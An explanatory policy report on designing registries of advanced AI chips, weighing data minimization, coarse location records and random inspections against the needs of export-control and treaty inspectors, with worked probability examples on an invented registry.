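# Data minimization and coarse records in the design of compute registries

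## What a compute registry records and what a breach would expose

A compute registry is an official record of who holds advanced AI chips, how many they hold, and where. Governments could use one to detect chip smuggling, to see who has enough chips to train the most powerful AI models, or to check that other countries are keeping an agreement about AI. The idea is a few years old and is still mostly a proposal. The obvious drawback is that anyone who stole a copy would learn what the government knows about these chips.

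Data minimization, which means collecting and keeping only the data that a stated purpose requires, is one way to limit the damage from a breach. A compute registry might record a region instead of a street address, leave out small owners, or delete entries after some months. Each omission reduces what a breach would expose, but it may also leave inspectors with less information, and how much that matters depends on what they are trying to do.

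### Chips, clusters and data centers

Training a modern AI model takes far more arithmetic operations than ordinary processors can perform in a reasonable time, so developers use specialized chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "AI chips" to mean high-end chips designed for AI work in data centers. Registry proposals mostly concern these chips, and none would cover laptops. The paper estimates that AI chips made up less than 1 percent of the high-end chips produced in 2022 and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

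A cluster is a group of chips connected by a fast network so that they work as a single system. The whole cluster usually sits in one data center, a building or campus with a heavy supply of power and cooling, because communication over long distances slows the work down. Chips differ in speed, so the number of chips alone can mislead. Analysts often convert counts into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. For example, 10,000 chips that each run twice as fast as an H100 make 20,000 H100-equivalents.

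Chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Sastry and colleagues point out that people can share data, algorithms and trained models easily, whereas a chip is a physical object, and a few companies dominate the hardest steps in making it.

The most pressing reason to keep track of chips is export control. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced ones to China, but smugglers get some of them there anyway. In *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), an announcement from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips may have reached China this way in 2024. The wide range shows how little anyone knows about the scale of the smuggling, though few people now dispute that it happens. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged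 it to senators in December 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

A compute registry can also support oversight of large training runs. A regulator who knows the size of a cluster can work out roughly what its owner could train on it. Sastry and colleagues take the H100's peak speed as 990 trillion operations per second and assume that training achieves about 30 percent of the peak. At that rate, 10,000 H100s running for 90 days perform about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than the 2 × 10²⁵ they cite for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, required companies to notify the government before the largest training runs and to report large data centers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

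If several countries agreed to limit AI training, each would want some assurance about the chips the others held. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists a registry of chip ownership and location as one building block for such checks, rates its feasibility as high and puts the time needed at less than a year. It pairs this with a registry of data centers, including buildings that have no AI chips today but could later.

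### Which task needs which field

A registry built for all of these purposes would hold at least six kinds of data. The purposes do not need them equally.

| Field | Export control | Oversight of large training runs | International agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number | Essential: ties a chip to its last registered owner | Little use | Useful if inspectors check chips one by one |
| Owner | Essential | Essential | Often secondary, since the state answers for its companies |
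| Site | Country at least; street address for visits | Enough detail to tell which chips form one cluster | Street address, for inspectors |
| Quantity and chip type | Follows from a full list of serial numbers | Essential | Essential |
| Transfers | Essential: the trail runs from seller to buyer | Helps in spotting rapid growth | Keeps the totals current |
| Contacts | For inspection notices | For emergencies | For arranging access |

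Serial numbers are the clearest example of data that one use of a registry requires and another does not. An export control officer who finds an H100 in a Shenzhen workshop can do little without knowing which company was supposed to have it, and can only find that out from the serial number. Someone overseeing training runs needs to know whether 50,000 chips sit in one cluster or in forty unrelated ones, so the record has to keep quantity, chip type and site together, but it need not identify each chip.

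The contacts field is more sensitive than it looks. It contains the names, telephone numbers and email addresses of the people who can let someone into a data center or approve a shipment out of it, and it is the only field on the list that identifies individuals.

### What the main proposals would collect

Sastry and colleagues describe an international registry in which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a ledger. They present it as an option, and the paper's many authors differ on which of its ideas they would want to see in force. Auditors would use the ledger to detect chips diverted to forbidden holders or places and to decide who is liable. Each chip would carry a physical identifier from the factory, though how to add one cheaply without harming the chip remains an open question. Evaders could hardly make their own unregistered "ghost chips", because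 almost nobody can build a factory anywhere near the state of the art.

The same paper considers what a corrupt or oppressive government might do with such a registry, and suggests confining it to chips, or volumes of chips, where individuals have little privacy at stake. To guard against leaks, it recommends narrowing the data that policymakers receive, using secure channels and limiting access. A full treatment of secure design is outside its scope.

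*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would start further up the supply chain, with chip manufacturers and suppliers. They would report production volumes, technical specifications and sales records to an international body, which would audit the companies, sometimes without warning. The body would have a good idea of how many chips exist and who first bought them. It would know less about a chip after its second or third sale, when smugglers are likely to get involved.

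CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) contains the most fully developed scheme. According to the paper, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, had no reliable way of knowing where chips were supposed to be. BIS would therefore build a registry of exported AI chips and their owners, and owners would have to report any resale, destruction or loss. Every two weeks, BIS would pick chips at random and give their owners short notice to produce them. Staff would check each chip's identifier, look for tampering and return the chip within a day or two. An owner who failed to produce a chip could face an investigation, a visit or a temporary ban on further purchases.

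Random draws keep the number of inspections small. Suppose that smugglers have taken N chips out of a stock of S. A single random draw misses all of them with probability 1 − N/S, and n draws all miss with probability of about (1 − N/S)ⁿ. To be confident to degree p of hitting at least one, BIS needs

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S).

If 10,000 of 1 million exported chips have been smuggled, inspecting a random sample of 229 gives a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Inspecting a new sample every six months takes about 460 inspections a year, or roughly one for every 2,000 chips. CNAS estimated that a pilot would cost under $1 million and that a full program able to carry out 30,000 inspections a year would cost $10–12 million annually.

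The formula is sound, but it depends on the registry in ways that affect how much data BIS would have to hold. A chip that was never registered cannot be selected for inspection. Smaller losses also take many more inspections to detect. The same calculation gives about 2,300 inspections per half-year to catch the disappearance of 1,000 chips instead of 10,000. Because BIS must be able to select a particular chip and write to its owner, the registry must have an entry for every exported chip, about a million by CNAS's estimate of the stock in 2023.

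The scheme requires little location data. CNAS calls on-site inspection the gold standard, but under its cheaper option, owners mail the chip to one of about 30 US commercial offices abroad, within a period too short for anyone to have fetched it from another country first. For that option, BIS needs to know which country a chip is in and whom to contact, but not the street address.

The proposal nearest to becoming law is the US Chip Security Act. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led its introduction in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored the companion bill. Under the text in ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), a company with an export license would have to tell BIS promptly if it had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone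 to the wrong user or had been tampered with.

Huizenga offered a later version in June 2026 as an amendment to the House's annual defense bill, and it explicitly authorizes a registry. Under the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce "may" maintain a record of covered chips that includes "the location and current end-user of each such product". The Secretary could also require anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or exporting the chips to supply the information. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States, so the record would cover American chips abroad but miss the large domestic clusters that matter most for overseeing training runs.

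The paragraph that creates this power sets no limit on how precise a location should be, how long Commerce may keep it or who may read it. Elsewhere, the amendment directs the Secretary to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risk, but only in later enhancements to the "chip security mechanisms", the methods for checking that chips are where they should be. It also directs Commerce to seek public comment on how companies should share information securely. The amendment would allow Commerce to design a sparse record but would not require it.

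Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), relaying reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip as acceptable mechanisms. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026, but Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. A registry is still useful alongside such checks, because a signal that places a chip in Singapore means little unless someone has recorded where the chip ought to be. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests combining a registry with location checks.

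As of December 4, 2026, the act was close to passage but not yet law. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Senator Banks, reported that the act would probably enter the Senate's defense bill with two other chip measures, and that a House committee had advanced versions of all three. Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and adds that Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. Negotiators had not released the final text, so it was unclear whether the power to keep a record would remain as Huizenga offered it.

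No government appears to run a compute registry today, although a classified one could exist. The Commerce Department has scattered pieces of the information a registry would hold, because license applications name a destination and a user. The closest thing to a working registry may turn out to be Nvidia's. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and can track processors for US government audits. A year later, Faisal reports, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (firms that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use the software. If that goes ahead, Nvidia's servers could hold a collection of chip locations worth stealing before any government has one.

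### Who would want a copy

A foreign state would have use for nearly everything in a compute registry. By adding up quantities by owner and country, its analysts could estimate, as a regulator would, which companies were able to train a new generation of models and how soon. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator's files would be a "uniquely attractive target for commercial and sovereign espionage". Their warning concerns reports of the computing power that developers use in training, which reveal more than a list of chips because they come closer to showing what a company has done, rather than what it could do. Sastry and colleagues also recall the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when exaggerated estimates of Soviet missiles pushed the United States to build more of its own, and they argue that openness about computing could calm a similar race. A government might plausibly choose to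 disclose national totals for that reason, but not a list of sites.

Most of the registry would be of little use to a smuggler. The valuable entries would be those for medium-sized holders in countries with weak enforcement, especially holders that have resold chips before, along with their contact names. A smuggler who had the serial numbers could try to put a genuine one on a dummy chip and send that to the inspectors, which is presumably one reason CNAS wants staff to look for tampering as well as read the identifier. A record of past inspections would help a smuggler judge which owners the authorities were watching.

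Saboteurs need very little data, but it must be exact. A list of ten addresses with the number of chips at each would be enough to choose a target, and serial numbers or sales histories would add nothing. The harm from leaking the addresses depends on what is already public. A very large data center draws so much power that it is hard to hide, so its address may be no secret. Its contents may well be secret, however. Sastry and colleagues note that cloud companies often release little about the location, capacity and operation of their large sites.

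Transfer records would interest competitors most. The dates and quantities of deliveries show how fast a rival is expanding, which supplier favors it and perhaps when its next model is due. This information is most useful while it is recent. A competitor might get it without breaking into the registry. Sastry and colleagues point out that a single employee who moves from the regulator to a rival firm could do substantial damage.

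## Measuring exposure and enforcement power

### The origins of data minimization

The idea of data minimization comes from privacy law. In 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its *Guidelines on the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data*, the first internationally agreed privacy principles. They do not use the term, but one paragraph calls for "limits to the collection of personal data", and the next says data should be relevant to their purpose and, as far as the purpose requires, accurate, complete and up to date. When the OECD (2013) revised the guidelines, it left these principles unchanged.

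Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) uses the term data minimization. It requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for their purpose. Because the data must be adequate, a registry that held too little for inspectors to use would fail the test, as would one that held more than necessary. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, tells organizations to work out the minimum they need, then hold that much and no more.

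These texts protect individuals, but most of a compute registry describes companies and machines, so privacy law would cover little of it beyond the contacts field. A closer precedent comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Paragraph 8 of the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the template for its inspection agreements, limits the agency to "the minimum amount of information and data consistent with carrying out its responsibilities". A state can also ask inspectors to read its most sensitive design documents on its own premises, so that the agency never holds a copy.

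Even so, the minimum is substantial. Under the same template, states give the IAEA each facility's location, capacity and business address. They report changes in stock within 30 days of the end of the month and ensure that records are kept for at least five years. Inspectors may verify the location, identity, quantity and composition of all the material the agreement covers.

The minimum has also grown. The discovery of undeclared nuclear material in some countries led the IAEA, in the 1990s, to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct (IAEA, 2022). A model protocol followed in 1997, and countries that accept it must report more, including details of their uranium mines. The designers of a compute registry should probably expect the data it needs to change if its task does.

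### Removing data and hiding data

In *Privacy Design Strategies*, Hoepman (2012) turned legal principles like these into eight strategies for designers of computer systems. Four concern the data. Hoepman's later booklet of the same title (2022) calls them minimize (process less data), separate (keep data apart), abstract (use less detail) and hide (keep data confidential or hard to link to a person). The other four concern how an organization behaves, for example whether it tells people what it holds about them.

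The main choices in designing a registry fit this scheme fairly well.

| Design choice | Strategy | Where the missing detail goes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave small holdings unlisted | Minimize | It never enters the registry |
| Delete records after a set period | Minimize | It is gone, unless a backup survives |
| Record a region instead of an address | Abstract | It stays with the owner |
| Record a range instead of an exact count | Abstract | It stays with the owner |
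| Keep owners' names apart from locations | Separate, plus hide if codes replace names | It sits in another file |
| Divide the registry into compartments | Separate | It sits in another compartment |
| Encrypt files or restrict access | Hide | It is still there for anyone with the key or permission |

Experts disagree about what counts as data minimization. *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2014) treats all four strategies as serving mainly necessity and data minimization. Hoepman's own 2012 comparison of the strategies with the legal principles assigns that role to all but separation. For a registry, it is more useful to ask whether the detailed data still exists somewhere a thief could reach.

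By that test, encryption and secrecy are not minimization, because they protect data that the government still holds, and the protection can fail. A corrupt official may have permission to read the files, and a thief who copies them in encrypted form can wait for the key to leak. As Hoepman puts it, "Nothing can go wrong with data you do not collect". Separation lies in between, because a thief who gets only one part learns less, but one who gets every part can put them back together.

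Encryption, however, has a large advantage over omitting data. Inspectors have the key, so they lose almost nothing, whereas an address left out of the registry is unavailable to them too. A sensible government would encrypt the whole registry and then decide which data it could do without.

### An example registry

The invented registry below provides definite numbers for comparing designs. Every calculation based on it is an illustration, not an estimate of the world's stock of chips. Each chip counts as one H100-equivalent, so the number of chips is also the total computing power in H100-equivalents.

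| Size of site | Sites | Chips at each | Total chips | Share of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10 | 50,000 | 500,000 | 50% |
| Medium | 90 | 4,000 | 360,000 | 36% |
| Small | 400 | 350 | 140,000 | 14% |
| All | 500 | | 1,000,000 | 100% |

The sites belong to 200 owners and lie in 20 regions. Owners file 20,000 records of chip movements a month. In its fullest form, the registry holds a serial number for every chip, along with the owner, street address, quantity, chip type, transfers and contacts.

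### What a thief would learn

Exposure is what a thief learns from a stolen copy of the registry beyond what was already public. It depends on how many records the thief gets and how detailed and old they are.

The number of records is the easiest of these to measure and probably the least informative. A thief who copied the whole example registry after a year would have 500 site entries, a million serial numbers and 240,000 movement records. The ten entries for the large sites would reveal where half the computing power is, while the million serial numbers, without the owners' names, would be of little use to most thieves.

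One way to measure an entry's detail is to count how many real possibilities fit it. A street address fits one site. If there are 500 sites in 20 regions, a region's name fits 25 sites on average, and a saboteur who knew only the region would still have to find the right site.

Some fields go out of date faster than others. A two-year-old chip count could badly mislead a competitor, but a two-year-old address is still correct if the data center has not moved. Deleting old transfer records therefore does little to protect a site whose current entry gives its address.

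The last measure requires some knowledge of what is already public. Suppose press reports have revealed the addresses of the ten large sites but not how many chips they hold. A breach would then reveal 490 new addresses and 500 new chip counts. Hiding the ten known addresses would achieve little, but hiding the counts could still be worthwhile.

Any weights used to combine the four measures into a single score would be arbitrary, because saboteurs and competitors want very different data. It is safer to ask what each kind of thief would gain from a given design.

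### What inspectors need

Enforcement power is the registry's ability to help detect, trace and prove a violation in time to act. It depends first on coverage, the share of relevant chips that have an entry. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) pointed out that buyers already held hundreds of thousands of AI chips, some of which governments might be unable to locate.

The chance of detection means little without an amount and a deadline. The IAEA roughly defines its targets as the probability of detecting the diversion of one "significant quantity" of nuclear material within a given period. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The agency sets its deadlines taking into account how long it would take to turn the material into weapon parts, which it estimates at 7 to 10 days for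 plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

AI chips have no agreed significant quantity. They also don't need converting, so a diverted chip can be used as soon as it has power and a network connection. The speed of detection therefore matters a great deal. If a forbidden training run takes 90 days and inspectors come once a year, they could arrive nine months after it ended. They might still punish the owner, but the model would already exist.

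Tracing means identifying the person responsible for a stray or missing chip. Under Shavit's proposal, the most recent holder would be responsible for any chip that disappears between the factory and the final buyer. This works only if someone records each handover.

Proof is harder, because the owner may be trying to deceive the inspectors. The tricks the IAEA lists include false records, dummy items, obstruction of inspectors and borrowing material from another facility for the length of an inspection. Borrowing would work well with chips. An owner who had secretly sold 500 chips could bring in 500 from another site for the day. An inspector who only counted the chips would miss the substitution, but one with a list of the site's serial numbers would notice it.

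### Random inspections

CNAS proposed random draws to find chips that are no longer with their owners. Shavit uses random draws to find chips that are still with their owners but have taken part in a forbidden training run.

In this proposal, software built into each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the part of an AI model in the chip's memory. The chip's owner would keep records of the training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors would pick chips at random from a directory of chips and their owners, and the owner could either let the inspectors in or send the chips to a neutral site.

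The inspectors would first match the serial number, which shows that this is the chip they selected and that the owner has not secretly resold it. They would then read the stored fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. Later, on computers that both sides trust, they would check whether the fingerprints match the owner's account of the training run, without seeing the confidential data. Shavit left open the large problem of ensuring that an owner cannot forge the account.

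The number of inspections follows from a small change to the formula for missing chips. For a run that lasts a year, it is

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − qN/S),

where p is the desired chance of detection, N is the number of chips in the run, S is the total stock and q is the chance that a participating chip holds a usable fingerprint. If chips record one fingerprint every ten days on average and inspectors draw a new sample every 30 days, q is about 95 percent.

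A fingerprint from before the run passed the legal limit doesn't prove a violation, since the owner might have stopped in time. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs that reach at least twice the limit. If the limit is 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, the illegal half of a run twice that size would occupy about 4,030 H100s for a year, even at full speed. In the example registry, about 600 inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching it. If the limit is 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly half the figure cited for GPT-4, the illegal half would need only 314 chips, and the same chance of catching it would require about 7,700 inspections a year.

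Using fewer chips for longer would hardly help the owner evade detection, because each chip would face more rounds of inspection. Spreading the run across several companies could help if inspectors looked at only one of them. Shavit proposes treating all owners as a single pool and sampling from the world's entire stock of chips. This requires many more inspections and a directory that covers every owner.

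The staff needed would still be modest. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if owners bring them to a central place. Catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take around 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

### Checking sites and checking chips

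A simpler inspection checks only whether the registry is accurate. Inspectors can sample either sites or individual chips, and the two methods need different data.

Suppose that 5 of the 500 site entries are false, because the buildings hold far fewer chips than their owners reported. Inspectors visit 50 sites at random and always recognize a false entry when they see one. They miss all five only if every false site is among the 450 they did not visit:

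P(miss) = (450/500) × (449/499) × (448/498) × (447/497) × (446/496) ≈ 0.59.

They therefore have about a 41 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. Reaching 90 percent would take 184 visits, more than a third of all sites. Four separate rounds of 50 visits would give about an 88 percent chance, but a false entry might then go unnoticed until the last round.

Inspectors can check more chips with the same 50 visits if they know roughly how big each site is. They could visit all ten large sites and choose the other 40 at random from the remaining 490. That would guarantee that they check half of all the chips. If the five false entries were all among the smaller sites, the chance of finding at least one would fall only from 41 to 35 percent.

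For a site visit, the registry must supply a street address, the number and type of chips, and a contact who can arrange access. It need not list serial numbers, though without them inspectors could mistake borrowed chips for the site's own.

Now suppose that 1,000 of the million chips are missing, and inspectors select 3,000 serial numbers at random and ask the owners to produce those chips. The inspectors have a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of discovering that at least one is missing. The chance is the same whether the chips disappeared from one warehouse or a hundred.

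Site visits would be much less likely to reveal a loss of this size. If smugglers emptied three small sites, they would take 1,050 chips, and visits to 50 randomly chosen sites would have a 27 percent chance of including at least one of the three.

However, checking serial numbers could require far more travel. The 3,000 chips would be spread over about 360 of the 500 sites: all the large ones, nearly all the medium ones and about 260 of the small ones. The method is practical mainly if owners send in the chips, which both CNAS and Shavit would allow. The registry would then need each chip's serial number, owner, contact and country, but not its street address.

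The 95 percent figure also depends on when the checks take place. If inspectors spread them evenly over a year, at 250 a month, they have about a 22 percent chance of finding a missing chip in the first month. The chance passes 50 percent near the end of the third month. Doing all 3,000 checks at once would be faster, but would leave none for chips that disappeared the following week.

On average, the sample would include only three of the 1,000 missing chips. To find out what happened to the rest, inspectors would have to check the same owners' other chips, which they can do only if the registry links each serial number to an owner. An owner might say that the three chips were sold legally. A record of transfers would help test that claim, and a buyer's report of the purchase would be better evidence than the seller's word.

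## Recording regions instead of exact sites

A street address is probably the most dangerous thing a saboteur could find in a compute registry, but inspectors need it to visit the data center. A registry could record only the region where a site lies, while the owner keeps the address. The protection this gives depends mainly on the size of the site, because the biggest data centers are hard to hide or mistake for anything else.

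### Ways to blur a location

One method is to round a site's coordinates. Rounding latitude and longitude to one decimal place puts the site in a grid cell about 11 km from north to south, and rounding to whole degrees increases that to 111 km. Grid cells are easy to calculate, but they can span borders. Singapore and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru share a whole-degree cell, so an export control officer could not tell from a record that coarse which country a chip was in.

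Districts and countries suit a registry better because they follow borders, where laws and inspectors' powers also stop. But they contain very different numbers of sites. A rural district might have only one data center, in which case naming the district identifies the site almost as well as an address would.

With random displacement, the registry moves each site a random distance in a random direction and stores the new point instead of the true one. The stored location is therefore precise but wrong, unlike a region that contains the site. If the new point is equally likely to fall anywhere within 10 km of the site, the typical (root-mean-square) error is about 7 km. If the registry drew a new point every month, a thief with a year of entries could average them and cut the error to about 2 km. The registry would therefore have to draw one point per site and keep it. Even then, a thief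 might soon find the site if the point landed in a field a few kilometers from the only building in the area with rows of cooling units.

The false location also causes trouble for inspectors, who compare what an owner declared with what they find. If the registry itself changed the location, a mismatch is not evidence that the owner lied. Displacement makes more sense for published maps and statistics, whose readers care about the overall pattern. A region is the better choice for a registry that has to support prosecutions.

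### How many sites share a label

Computer scientists have a standard measure of this kind of protection, called k-anonymity. Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, considered a hospital or bank that wants to share records with researchers without revealing whom they describe. In the definition on Sweeney's laboratory page, a release provides k-anonymity if nobody can distinguish any person's information in it from that of at least k − 1 other people in it. A larger k hides each person among more people.

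The same test works for data centers. Take one region of the example registry, and suppose that it contains 25 sites.

| Size of site | Sites in the region | Chips at each | Sites a thief would check, on average, to find a particular one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1 | 50,000 | 1 |
| Medium | 4 | 4,000 | 2.5 |
| Small | 20 | 350 | 10.5 |

The value of k is 25 for the region's name alone. But the registry also lists the number of chips at each site, and a thief would read the two fields together. Only one site in the region has 50,000 chips, so k is 1 for region and chip count combined. That site holds 68 percent of the region's 73,000 chips, so it is the one a saboteur would most want to find.

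Using larger regions would not be a practical way to hide the large sites. The example registry has only ten, so if each had to share its region with at least four other sites of similar size, there could be only two regions, each covering about half the world. The same rule would allow up to 18 regions for medium sites and 80 for small ones, if the sites were evenly spread. A designer could vary the precision by size in this way, but the registry would then give the least precise locations for the sites that regulators most need to find. Blurring the chip counts too would make the large sites less conspicuous, but it would also make inspectors' work harder.

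Records can also leak information when k is high, because k measures only how many entries look alike, not what they have in common. If the region's four medium sites all belonged to one company, a thief would learn that the company had 16,000 chips there without having to tell the sites apart.

### Evidence from mobile phones

Coarse locations protect people rather badly. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* examines three months of phone records from a million people. Each record gives only the hour and the antenna, so a single record reveals little about where someone was. The study measures unicity, which de Montjoye and colleagues had formally defined as the share of people who can be singled out by a given number of known times and places.

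Three such points singled out 98 percent of people in a sample of 100,000 and only slightly fewer, 93 percent, in the full million. Two points singled out 69 percent of the million. In the Chinese city of Shenzhen, *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points identified nearly 75 percent of people, and that further points never raised the share much above that.

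A few records of where someone was can identify them, because few other people match all of the records. If one person in a thousand was near a certain antenna at a certain hour, two independent records of that kind would fit only one person in a million. Real movements are not independent, since people who live near each other often work near each other, so the actual reduction is smaller, but a few records still rule out almost everyone.

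A data center does not move, so an entry that gives the same region in January and June reveals nothing new about its location the second time. The phone results therefore cannot be used to estimate how fast a thief could locate a building from repeated entries. They do show the danger of judging one field at a time, because a registry's other fields can help narrow down the location, as the extra points did in the phone data.

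Of the other details in a registry entry, the owner's name does the most to reveal a site's exact location. Suppose a company has three sites, each placed at random in one of 20 regions. The chance that a given site shares its region with neither of the others is (19/20)², or about 90 percent. The owner's name and the region together would therefore usually identify a single site, and the company's website or a local newspaper might give its address. Recording regions hides locations much better if the registry stores owners' names separately.

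Unlike buildings, chips move, and their transfer records form a trail similar to a phone's location history. If a batch of 350 chips went to one region in March and another in August, someone who knew about both deliveries could probably find the batch in the records and follow its later moves, even if the records listed only regions.

### What satellites and permits already show

Coarse records can't hide sites that are visible from space. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced an open database of large AI data centers from the research group Epoch AI. The database tracks their construction and capacity, and how much power, land and hardware the biggest AI companies are using.

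The method does not require secret information. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the researchers first find sites through news reports, satellite images and their earlier work. They then study commercial satellite images along with any building permits and company disclosures, and use models to estimate each site's power capacity, computing power and cost. TechSpot describes cooling equipment as one of the main clues. AI data centers produce so much heat that some of this equipment sits outside the building, usually on the roof or around the edges, where it is visible in satellite images.

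In images of Colossus 2, the data center that Elon Musk's company xAI built near Memphis, Tennessee, the researchers spotted finished battery facilities and connected gas turbines. They combined the images with Musk's statements to conclude that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were running there. Replacing the site's address with "Tennessee" in a registry would not hide its location. An exact chip count might still be new information, but in this case Musk had more or less announced it.

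Public data on AI data centers has large gaps. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the sites it tracked held about 15 percent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to a passage quoted in an article reposted on the social media site Poliverso. The article adds that some construction records are not public because state and local laws vary. Epoch was already widening its search, and its coverage has presumably grown. Its *AI data centers* page shows an update on November 23, 2026, and a report from that month on Huawei's Horinger data center in China. There are also private maps. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, mentions a model that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells to companies and does not publish.

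Whether a satellite can find a site depends largely on the site's size. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so the chips at one of the example registry's large sites would need 35 megawatts, not counting cooling, compared with 2.8 megawatts at a medium site and about 245 kilowatts at a small one. The small site could fit into a few rooms of an ordinary commercial data center, which would look the same from above whether its machines were training AI models or storing bank records.

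Coarse location records mainly protect these smaller sites and tenants in shared buildings. They protect best against people who have little information beyond the stolen registry, such as a gang that wants to steal the chips. They protect less against a foreign intelligence service, which has its own satellites and informants, though even it would need some effort to locate hundreds of small sites.

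Recording only the region gives less protection to large sites in secretive countries. If nobody outside a government knows that a province contains a 50,000-chip data center, an entry with the province's name and the chip count reveals the important fact. A foreign state could then search satellite images of the province for a building of the right size. The countries that had published the least would therefore lose the most from a breach of an international registry, even if every member reported only regions.

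### What inspectors lose

A site visit requires a more precise location than a region. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe how BIS (the US export control agency) or an accredited auditor might inspect a site. Before the visit, the company would send its export license, a list of serial numbers, a floor plan and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors would then count the chips, read the serial numbers on a random sample and check that the machines work.

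If the registry held only a region, inspectors would first have to ask the owner for the address, which would take time and warn the owner. A small site's 350 chips would fit in 44 eight-chip servers, which one truck could carry, so the owner might be able to bring in borrowed servers in a single night.

Advance warning of an inspection also allows more elaborate deception. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly filled a facility with non-working replica servers to stand in for machines already in China, and put labels and serial-number stickers on the replicas. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

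Recording only a region does little to hinder the many inspections that involve advance warning. If an owner has to submit a floor plan and a list of staff before the visit, inspectors can ask for the address in the same letter without giving anything more away. Only an unannounced visit depends on having the address beforehand.

Unannounced visits may be rare. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the US bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved destination as one of several methods the Commerce Department could choose. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not require inspections to be random or at short notice, so owners could move incriminating objects before an inspection. This objection would apply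 however precise the registry was.

Leaving out the address does more lasting harm to verification. Inspectors can disprove a claim that chips are in a particular building, but if an owner registers only "northern Malaysia", the owner can wait for the inspectors' letter and then name any building in the region that has enough chips that week. Two owners in the same region could even name the same building on different dates.

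Other government files may supply some of the location detail that the registry omits. US exporters must submit shipment details electronically before the goods leave, and BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can all read them. Avellar and Grunewald warn that these filings show the total shipped over time, not what is at a site now. The filings could still help inspectors find the first place a chip went, but they could also help a thief do so. Removing addresses from the registry therefore achieves less if the shipping files are easier to steal.

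### Disclosing addresses only for inspections

As a compromise, owners could keep their addresses private and disclose them only when inspectors select their sites. This works only if owners cannot choose an address after their site is selected, and ordinary cryptography can prevent this.

At registration, the owner would put the address and a long random number through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that nobody can practically turn back into the original text. The registry would store only the fingerprint. When inspectors selected the site, the owner would disclose the address and the number, and the inspectors would recompute the fingerprint and check that it matched. Without the random number, someone who stole the registry could compute the fingerprint of every address in the region and see which one was in the registry. An owner who refused to disclose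 the number, or claimed to have lost it, would have to count as failing the inspection.

This would restore most of the evidence lost by recording only the region, but it would not remove the warning. Inspectors could shorten the warning by travelling to the region before asking for the address, with a deadline of a few hours. That works only if they can cross the region in less time than it takes to move the chips, which is a reason not to make regions very large.

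The agency could also request addresses from more owners than it intends to visit. If it requested 100 addresses and visited 50 of the sites, each owner asked would face an even chance of an inspection. Honest owners would lose little, while dishonest ones would have to prepare for a visit that might never come. However, the agency would hold twice as many addresses as it would if it asked only the owners it planned to visit.

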